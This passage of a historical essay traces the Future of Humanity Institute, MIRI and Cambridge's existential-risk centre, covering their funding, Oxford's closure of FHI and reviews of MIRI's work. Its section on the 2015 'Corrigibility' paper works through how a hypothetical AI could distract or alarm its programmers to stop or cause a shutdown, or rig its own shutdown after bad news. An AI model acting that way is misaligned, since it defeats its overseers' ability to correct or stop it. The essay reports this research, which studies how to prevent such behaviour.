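Here *r* is the reward just received, γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight, and *s′* is the new situation. Q-learning uses the best action *a* available in that situation, while Sarsa uses *a′*, the action actually taken next, so an action forced by a human affects Sarsa's estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible by their definition, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

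An AI specialist could check this proof even if they thought superintelligence was absurd. But the result is narrow. It applies to simple learners that can try every action many times, and it offers little protection against a system that understands it can be switched off and plans to prevent it.

Owain Evans and colleagues at the institute also ran experiments. In *Trial without error* (2017), a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life in a particular way. A second program then learned to do the blocking. This prevented every catastrophe when the forbidden moves were simple to recognise. In a harder game, the game-playing program found situations in which the blocker failed, and the researchers calculated that their method would need an impossible amount of human labour in more complicated settings. Ng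 had said he didn't know how to work productively on the problem, but these experiments gave other people a method with a measured failure that they could try to improve on.

One of Bostrom's colleagues at the institute, the engineer Eric Drexler, was a serious critic of its approach. Best known for his work on nanotechnology, he argued in the book-length *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) that there is often little need for a single system that pursues goals, because companies could get most of the benefit from many separate AI services, each with a limited job.

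Sandberg credits the conference papers with helping to make technical AI safety a credible field. That is plausible, but other groups began publishing at the same conferences in the same years, and he offers no way to separate FHI's contribution from theirs. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements that developers of large language models now use. This is good evidence of whom the institute attracted, but weaker evidence that it produced the method.

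### The finances

For its first decade FHI lived on small and irregular sums. The main ones, from Sandberg's report, were these:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
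| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Sandberg estimates that from 2005 to 2016 the Martin School supplied 60% of the money, Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. The first four rows total roughly £400,000 a year, part of which paid for work on other subjects. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared weakness by all relying on the same few catastrophe models, as banks had before the financial crisis. FHI helped to produce a scoring system for this risk in 2015. The question was sensible, but Sandberg admits that it was "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed the research to another Oxford group.

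*Superintelligence* improved the institute's standing with donors. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling £14.9 million, more than three times the total in the first four rows of the table, which was raised over a decade. The 2018 donation was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history and came with few conditions, so staff no longer had to disguise their interests.

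Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The faculty could process only a limited number of appointments, and later it stopped them altogether. University rules also restricted whom FHI could hire. According to Sandberg, hiring a senior researcher whose discipline belonged to another faculty was "nearly impossible to arrange", and the insistence on conventional academic careers ruled out other good candidates. His account supports the suspicion that posts in a subject spread across several departments would be hard to fill in any one of them. It also explains his conclusion that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

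### Forty people and a governance team

The institute still grew quickly. It had around 40 staff just before the pandemic, not counting interns and visitors, and a plan of its offices from October 2019 shows desks in almost every usable space. In 2018 it began two programmes. One, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, paid young researchers to spend two years at the institute, and the other supported doctoral students from departments across Oxford. Of everything FHI did, these programmes came closest to the usual academic work of training newcomers.

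FHI's largest team worked on AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. FHI's researchers had concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because developers could decline to use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled one reason developers might do so in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking less care. The first to finish wins everything, and the chance of disaster depends on how careless the winner was. More teams, and more hostility between them, make disaster more likely. Better information about rivals' progress can also increase the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take less care.

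Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, and published a research agenda for the subject the following year. His team studied China's AI capabilities, the malicious use of AI, and ways for companies to share very large profits from it. In 2021 the team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI had always intended successful research areas to become independent, but according to Sandberg the team also left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration.

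### The freeze and the closure

One staff member at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) told Ough that in 2019 the staff wrote a shared list of things that might destroy the institute, and that many suggested some form of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze. A freeze on both hiring and fundraising began in 2020. That year FHI was still advertising on its website about eight salaried places for young researchers, to start in spring 2021. The faculty made occasional exceptions after negotiation but never restored normal hiring.

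Short contracts made the freeze far more damaging. As an illustration, if 40 people hold contracts that average two and a half years, 16 contracts end each year, and at FHI's usual rate of renewal about 11 of the 16 people leave. Without replacements, the staff falls by roughly half in two years. The real decline was also severe. By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level, despite all the money that had arrived since. Sandberg wrote in a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that the rapid turnover "really bit us once we could not hire".

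The people who remained were also losing confidence in how Bostrom ran the institute. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote a letter praising Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticising his management. According to Ough, who read the letter, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but said it had set the institute back administratively by about a year.

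Two scandals followed. FHI had moved into a building with several organisations from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In late 2022 the movement's richest new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have defrauded the customers of his cryptocurrency business. In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email and called it disgusting. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words, as the Guardian reported in *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Some academics found the apology evasive.

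Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When staff asked about FHI's future, the university said it would discuss this only with the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

Senior staff had meanwhile considered several solutions: appointing a chief executive to manage the institute under Bostrom's intellectual direction, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. None succeeded. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned in March 2024 from a university technician, who had come about his computer, that FHI was closing.

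### Why Oxford closed it

The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement describes the freeze, the decision on contracts and the closure. Oxford has confirmed the closure and has not publicly disputed the rest, so these events are well established, but Oxford's reasons for them are not. The university told the philosophy blog Daily Nous that it had taken a "difficult decision", in a statement reproduced in the forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. In both statements, it praised the institute's contribution but gave no reason for closing it.

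Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him privately was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He said he also asked whether the email had played any part, and the university told him it had not. Oxford hasn't contradicted this account, but Bostrom is the only source for it.

Former staff blame the faculty. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and everyone from FHI whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to stifle the institute. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an administrator counted 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for an expansion of FHI's Covid-19 forecasts, but the expansion never happened because accepting the grant and using it to hire outside software engineers proved too difficult. These cases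 show that Oxford was poorly suited to urgent work, but not that anybody wanted to destroy the institute. Staff have so far made public no evidence for the suspicion that the faculty sabotaged the move to physics.

The evidence for the institute's own failings is stronger, because insiders have admitted them. Sandberg writes that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and failed to reorganise properly as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator who became the founding executive director of its sister centre at Cambridge, wrote that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of the offences Ough records are minor. Staff used the wrong email program, travelled without risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty with the bill.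 A director on good terms with his faculty could have settled these matters informally, but Bostrom, by all accounts, spent little time on that relationship.

The two sides also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". When FHI was short of money, it had to produce the kind of work the faculty valued. Open Philanthropy's funding removed that obligation, and with it much of the faculty's reason to value having FHI there. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on big questions about the future in the same faculty but published more conventional philosophy, was still open when FHI closed, so Oxford's bureaucracy can't fully explain FHI's closure.

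Others thought Oxford wanted to escape an embarrassment. Cherwell, the student newspaper, reported the closure in *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggested that the university was trying to distance itself from Bostrom's ideas about race and intelligence. The Guardian's article, which GHLL (2024) reposted, described Bostrom in its headline as backed by Elon Musk, though it put Musk's donation at £1 million, about a fifteenth of what Open Philanthropy gave. It also quoted Bostrom, who called the closure "death by bureaucracy".

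Embarrassment probably wasn't the original cause, since the freeze began in 2020, more than two years before the email resurfaced or Bankman-Fried fell. Nobody outside the university can rule out that the two scandals made the institute harder to rescue. But Oxford doesn't seem to have lost interest in the subject. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and, as Ough drily observes, much more respect for classical philosophy.

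Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, also told Ough that much of the institute's research was poor and perhaps harmful, because it split existential risk into separate dangers and neglected the institutions that produce them. She thought Bostrom's stubbornness helped him as a philosopher but made him a worse head of an institute. Her criticism of the research is a dispute about method, and there is no sign that it influenced Oxford. Her criticism of Bostrom's leadership is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's letter and largely with Sandberg's own list of failures.

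On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that FHI outgrew an arrangement designed for a few philosophers, and neither side did enough to replace it. Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef with holes where odd fish can hide, and says in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that his institute "grew too big for its hole". Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The governance team did leave, and could hire and raise money while its former colleagues could not. The rest of the staff had been reluctant to follow because they valued their connection with Oxford.

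## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: research outside the university

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) belonged to no university, so nobody could stop it from hiring, as Oxford's administrators could with FHI. It could study whatever its staff thought most important and employ people whom no faculty would have considered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading thinker, was self-taught, and Nate Soares, who later directed it, had been an engineer at Google. But its researchers also worked without the supervisors, examiners and sceptical colleagues who tell academics when their work is weak. When a funder asked computer science professors to judge MIRI's research in 2016, most were unimpressed.

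### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Yudkowsky founded the organisation in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first official mission, quoted by Timelines Wiki, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "friendly" meant having goals compatible with what people want. But its staff spent years on advocacy, writing for the public, cultivating well-known intellectuals and co-hosting an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Some of their plans had little to do with AI. In notes from an interview with the staff, Karnofsky (2011) recorded a proposal for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet.

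Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, whose readers kept asking about the institute. He wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In 2012 he explained why at length on LessWrong, a discussion site that had grown out of Yudkowsky's blog posts.

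Much of the critique concerned the institute's competence. Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements, few publications per person, and no goals for measuring progress. Staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating would.

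Karnofsky also thought the institute's theory might make AI more dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if a "friendly" system designed by its researchers were switched on, even after a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the proof. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An "agent" would run the same calculation and then carry out the answer. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He also thought its scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence, and that more specialised programs might first change the world enough to make any theory written in 2012 useless.

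In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky answered that calling a design a tool does little to make its mathematics safe. Tools may well be safer, but people have strong reasons to turn them into agents. A system administrator in the same discussion said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act without asking him. AI companies have since done much the same with language models, which answered questions before they carried out tasks.

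The institute accepted most of the criticism of its management. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or had no clear published answer. When he first telephoned its advisers, most told him that nobody at the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization".

In 2013 the institute sold the "Singularity" brand, renamed itself MIRI and made mathematical research its main work. The critique probably hastened this change, since it had faulted the institute's low research output, among other main charges, but it can't be the only cause. Muehlhauser's reforms had begun in 2011, and a workshop in November 2012 had produced a mathematical result that Paul Christiano was developing a year later. The research programme was still rudimentary. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation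 about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe the open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

MIRI was still tiny in July 2015, when Soares wrote in its *An Astounding Year* that the research team had three members. He estimated that fewer than five people anywhere had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier. He expected some people to look back on a conference in Puerto Rico that January as the field's birthplace. MIRI won $300,000 in the grants competition that followed the conference.

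### A machine that accepts correction

One problem MIRI studied was how to keep a powerful system's goal open to correction. Programmers will make mistakes when they give the system its goal, and they will want to repair them, but by the instrumental convergence thesis the system would have a reason to protect the goal it already has. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction, and asked how to design one. They presented the paper in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics at the annual AAAI conference.

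"Corrigibility" rejected the obvious solution of penalising deception and resistance, because a system with a reason to mislead its programmers would still search for methods that fell outside the definition of deception. The paper compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Instead they studied a small model. The system takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the system acts again. One scoring rule, *N*, measures its normal work, and another, *S*, measures how well it shuts down. The task is to combine them into a single rule that meets five requirements:

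- The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent the press.
- It has no reason to cause the press.
- Any new machines or programs it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal work.

Paying the system a fixed number of points for shutting down seems natural, but almost any number is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a day's work is worth 100 points and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. By spending 10 points' worth of work, the system can distract them and cut the chance to 10%, or alarm them and raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are then:

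| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Distract them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **83** | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

If the reward for being shut down is too small, the system tries to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too large, the system misbehaves in order to be switched off. Only a reward close to the value of continuing to run removes both incentives, and that value changes as the system's prospects change.

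Armstrong had proposed a technique called "utility indifference", which adjusts the payment automatically. If nobody presses the button, the system scores *N*. If somebody does, it scores *S* + *f*, where

*f* = E[*N* | not pressed] − E[*S* | pressed].

E is the average the system expects after its first action. Adding the value of *N* compensates the system for the work it will miss, and subtracting the value of *S* cancels anything it would gain by shutting down, so both outcomes are worth the same. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system shuts down on command, and that it would not give up even a little normal work just to change the chance that the button is pressed.

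Unfortunately, the same compensation gives the system no incentive to make sure the button works. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort. The system won't make that effort, because *f* would fully compensate it for a disastrous shutdown.

The system can also gain by having itself shut down after bad news. If a coin toss will bring 10 points from normal work for heads and none for tails, waiting for the result is worth 5 points on average. But the system could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of *N* without a press is 10, and *f* gives the system 10 points after tails as well. Arranging its own shutdown has raised its average from 5 points to 10. A more powerful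 system without access to its button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad result, so that people would switch it off.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They saw no such fix for the building machinery, because compensation is the core of the method. They called the overall problem "wide-open" and couldn't say how much work a system should sacrifice to keep its button working, or what "shut down" means halfway through a construction job, when stopping every crane at once could hurt someone.

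The 2015 paper reported only partial failures, but it gave other researchers an exact problem to work on. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind proved a result about interrupted robots that dealt with a related question for existing learning programs, and a group at Berkeley later tried making the machine uncertain about its own goal. Academic philosophers took up the problem too, though slowly. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, published in *Philosophical Studies* nine years after the workshop, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) proposed systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They also tried to answer the 2015 paper's objection that such systems would manipulate people into pressing the button.

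### What the reviewers thought

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had to decide whether to fund MIRI. Few people had the background to judge the research, so Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent papers or results. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) shared the reading with seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy from FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then spent a day comparing their impressions.

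Four of the five submissions dealt with "logical uncertainty". Nobody knows the digit of π at position 10^100, so a sensible person would give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because mathematics fixes the digit, so its probability must be 0 or 1. MIRI wanted a theory for reasoners that lack the time to work everything out. The fifth paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that check proofs about programs like themselves, which a system would need to do to verify its own upgrades.

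In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer calls the results of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper an important milestone and estimates that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Open Philanthropy's advisers were also impressed, but doubted that future AI would reason by proving theorems.

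The papers on logical uncertainty fared much worse. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for assigning consistent probabilities to mathematical statements, but its running time grew so fast that nobody could use it. One professor thought the MIRI researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", though he admitted he hadn't read their other papers carefully. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* dealt with making predictions when the answers arrive later and later. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two", and another found gaps in its main proof.

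Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

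Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, and thought it could defend any annual amount from nothing up to that figure. In August 2016 it gave $500,000 for one year, which was about a quarter of MIRI's budget and, according to MIRI (2016), the largest grant MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy gave the money partly to recognise MIRI's past work, which had included in-depth writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was writing about it that way. It also valued having some researchers who expected standard approaches to fail, and knew its judgement of the mathematics might be wrong.

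### MIRI's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the individual criticisms. He agreed that neither of the two poorly received papers was compelling alone. One presented a method that respected the logical relations between statements, the other a method that learned from patterns, and MIRI was interested in why it was surprisingly hard to do both. He said nobody at MIRI was looking for practical algorithms yet. He considered even an absurdly slow method an advance, because the existing ideal theories of learning could not be computed at all.

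Soares had also predicted the outside reviews before seeing them. His forecasts for the three published papers are a fair test of his claim that a lukewarm reception would be weak evidence about the quality of the work.

| Paper | Forecast: bad, middling, good | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25%, 65%, 10% | Good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20%, 60%, 20% | Middling |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35%, 57%, 8% | Bad |

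He anticipated the reviewers' general lack of enthusiasm and a specific complaint that the paper on delayed answers ignored standard simplifications. But he had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found an incorrect result, and he later conceded that one proof was "a bit lax" and published clarifications. He underrated the paper that the reviewers liked best. He expected a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another to do better, but the reviews did not cover it. That paper appeared at an established conference on uncertainty in AI.

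Soares thought the main disagreement was over two other points. He was more convinced than Open Philanthropy's advisers that it would be very hard to make a powerful system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. Ten years later, the leading systems are neural networks that their developers only partly understand, so MIRI has not changed the direction of AI as it hoped to. It is still unsettled whether such systems can be made safe anyway.

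Yudkowsky proposed a different standard of success. He thought progress in the subject consisted mainly of conceptual clarity, and that useful solutions would have cores so simple that reviewers would think they could have found them too. *Corrigibility* fits that description fairly well. But the standard gives funders almost no protection against trivial work, because reviewers would respond to a trivial idea in the same way.

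MIRI's position soon improved, when a leading machine learning researcher very favourably reviewed "logical induction", a theory in which MIRI's researchers had combined the two approaches. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announces $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate, and gives that review as a main reason. The review supports MIRI's view that the two unimpressive papers were leading somewhere, but one reader's opinion is thin evidence, and most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further $2,652,500 over two years.

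### The price of independence

Soares argued that a research nonprofit should take on problems that are "an awkward fit for academia", because universities already employ people to work on the others. FHI's early years support his argument. Its researchers spent much of their time on grants for other subjects, while MIRI could spend months on a shutdown button for a hypothetical machine. A doctoral student in 2014 would have had trouble defending that topic to a supervisor.

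The same freedom made MIRI's work hard for others to use. The institute released many of its papers as its own technical reports, and some later appeared at workshops or small specialist conferences. One reviewer asked why the paper on delayed answers hadn't tried the simplest standard method, and Soares replied that an example in the paper was constructed to show that method failing. Casual readers were unlikely to notice what an expert paid to read the paper had missed. Soares also admitted that the notation, which an ordinary supervisor would have fixed before publication, was stranger than it needed to be because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

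Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, and had left some reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with the institute. It gave no examples or numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown. MIRI's lack of credentials probably made matters worse, but nobody has separated the effect of credentials from that of the style and the unusual mathematics.

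MIRI tried to move closer to ordinary AI research. In May 2016 it announced a second research agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, divided the agenda into eight topics. One was how a program can detect that its training examples are ambiguous. The paper illustrated this with an old parable about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks, but had only learned that the Soviet ones were photographed on sunny days. Machine learning researchers could recognise this as a problem in their own field. But Taylor was then the only person at MIRI with much practical experience of machine learning, and Open Philanthropy doubted that the institute had any advantage in that field.

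### Back to advocacy

Technical research remained MIRI's main work until about 2022. MIRI (2025) says it has since turned to warning people about the race to build superintelligence. It writes that its earlier "efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

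Soares is now MIRI's president and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years. MIRI has a team working on how governments could control advanced AI, and in October 2026 it updated a memo collecting evidence that China is willing to cooperate. At the end of 2025, MIRI tried to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

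## The Cambridge centres: existential risk and the future of intelligence

Two founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had the academic standing that MIRI lacked. Huw Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, and Martin Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Their co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a software engineer who had helped to create Skype. Price recalls in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that when he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued up to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. Price thought ridicule was keeping serious people away from existential risk. The founders hoped that scholars would find the subject safer to study if people with reputations like theirs took it up first.

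### Borrowed reputations

In 2011 Price and Tallinn happened to share a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Tallinn said that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price then talked to Rees, who was well known for his interest in threats to humanity, and they invited Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge. During that visit the three agreed to set up a centre. Its website opened in June 2012, and the university announced the plan that November.

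Rees soon widened the range of subjects to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, so AI was only one of several dangers. CSER still quotes its founders' aim of putting a little of Cambridge's brainpower and scientific reputation to work on humanity's long-term survival.

They also recruited advisers, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price told Hebden that they had deliberately chosen very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness that these risks can have".

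### Three years without researchers

The centre had no premises, no research staff and no long-term funding when Cambridge announced it. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the centre day to day, told Hebden that people wrongly imagined a university gives money to a centre because its founders are famous.

In January 2013 the founders Price and Rees, together with Nick Bostrom of FHI and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid passed two rounds of assessment. In a progress report that summer, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that the centre would be hiring a full research team the next spring if the bid succeeded.

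The European bid lost in the final round, and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council then turned down a second application. Reviewers had ranked both highly. Ó hÉigeartaigh told a reader of his report that the European bid had always been unlikely to succeed, because it asked for a lot of money for something that was "not a 'traditional' academic discipline". That is the applicant's explanation, and research councils also reject many good proposals in established subjects. Still, the European bid failed despite having four eminent applicants, and the loss delayed the first appointments by more than a year.

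In the meantime, Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach and grant applications. This included buying part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI, where he was still a manager. CSER reported that two more donors later added to the seed money. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation, and Victoria Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and already knew Cambridge's fundraising office.

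One reader asked why the founders didn't just pay for the research themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees were not rich enough, and that Tallinn was already giving to MIRI, FHI and other groups. He added that a centre funded by respected academic bodies would probably look more reputable than one funded by its own organisers. The centre's reputation was its main asset, so it had a reason to keep applying even to the councils most likely to refuse it.

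### What a centre could do without staff

The centre could bring people together. In February 2014 Price, Rees and Tallinn put their case in a public lecture, *Existential Risk* (2014). The German government's scientific attaché had approached the centre in autumn 2013, which led to a joint meeting on existential risk in September 2014 and then two workshops on biotechnology and influenza. The centre also helped organise a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Tallinn supported.

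Its first monthly seminar, in March 2015, shows what such meetings could achieve. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had tried to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that this was too dangerous, using the standard calculation for a rare disaster:

expected deaths = probability of a pandemic × deaths if it happens.

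Lipsitch estimated at least 2,000 expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work. If a pandemic killed a billion people, a yearly chance of only about two in a million of causing one would produce that figure. He thought the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate were a thousand times too high. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written one of the H5N1 studies, replied that without such experiments nobody could tell which natural mutations mattered, whether existing vaccines would work, or when a government should start stockpiling drugs.

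CSER had brought two experts together to debate the size of a catastrophic risk in front of an audience, and nobody treated the subject as science fiction. But both had done their research elsewhere, and CSER had no researchers of its own, so it could do little to resolve their disagreement afterwards.

Price told Hebden that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". The timing fits, but *Superintelligence* was published and machine learning advanced rapidly in the same two years, and either could account for most of the change. Nobody has measured how much the centre's famous names contributed.

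### A job for which no department trains people

By spring 2015 CSER had raised enough money to advertise for up to four postdoctoral researchers. The advertisement described three projects, on the ethics of extreme technological risk, spotting new dangers early, and encouraging responsible innovation. Applicants could also propose a different project in up to 1,500 words.

Leplen, a user of the forum LessWrong, was interested but puzzled by the advertisement. It named three senior researchers: an economist, a conservation biologist and a geographer. Leplen found it unclear which department "All the things that might possibly go wrong" belonged in, and asked what counted as a relevant field, which journals would publish the work, and what jobs the new researchers could expect two years later. Postdocs normally work under someone who knows their subject, and Leplen pointed out that this starts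 to fail when a centre has no expert in the newcomer's field.

Price answered that the researchers would publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines, and that most would go on to careers in those disciplines. Ó hÉigeartaigh offered to find outside advisers case by case. The previous year he had arranged for a candidate who wanted to study deliberately cooling the climate to spend part of the post with a specialist's group in Germany, but the funder then rejected the proposal. He suggested that a computer scientist could split the week between CSER and a technical group.

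These were sensible answers, and they protected the people CSER hired. A philosopher who published in philosophy journals could still get a job in a philosophy department. But researchers who publish in separate journals and return to separate departments do not form a field with its own examiners and peer reviewers. Price expected "some opportunities for more specialised career paths" once the funding grew.

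CSER's team grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). The update names seven members besides Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Only Yang Liu, who studied decision theory for advanced AI, had AI as a main subject. The others worked on topics such as biological risk, disaster law and the ethics of population.

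Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the update, attributed this balance partly to the founders, whose standing and connections had helped CSER win its first grants. Those grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, and he hoped to win money for scientists and engineers later. Most of the grants paid only for research, so the centre was short of administrators. Without new funding, it would run out of money in September 2018. One of the main grants, recorded in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, ended that month.

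The Isaac Newton Trust, a local funder, then awarded CSER £668,145 over five years for salaries, according to its *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). The next-largest grant to any part of Cambridge at that meeting was £100,000. The trust usually requires recipients to find matching funds, and in *Fundraising Success* Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked nine other named donors, including the Future of Life Institute and several family foundations. They wrote that the centre had grown from a "start-up" into an established part of the university. Its funding was secure until 2024.

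### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

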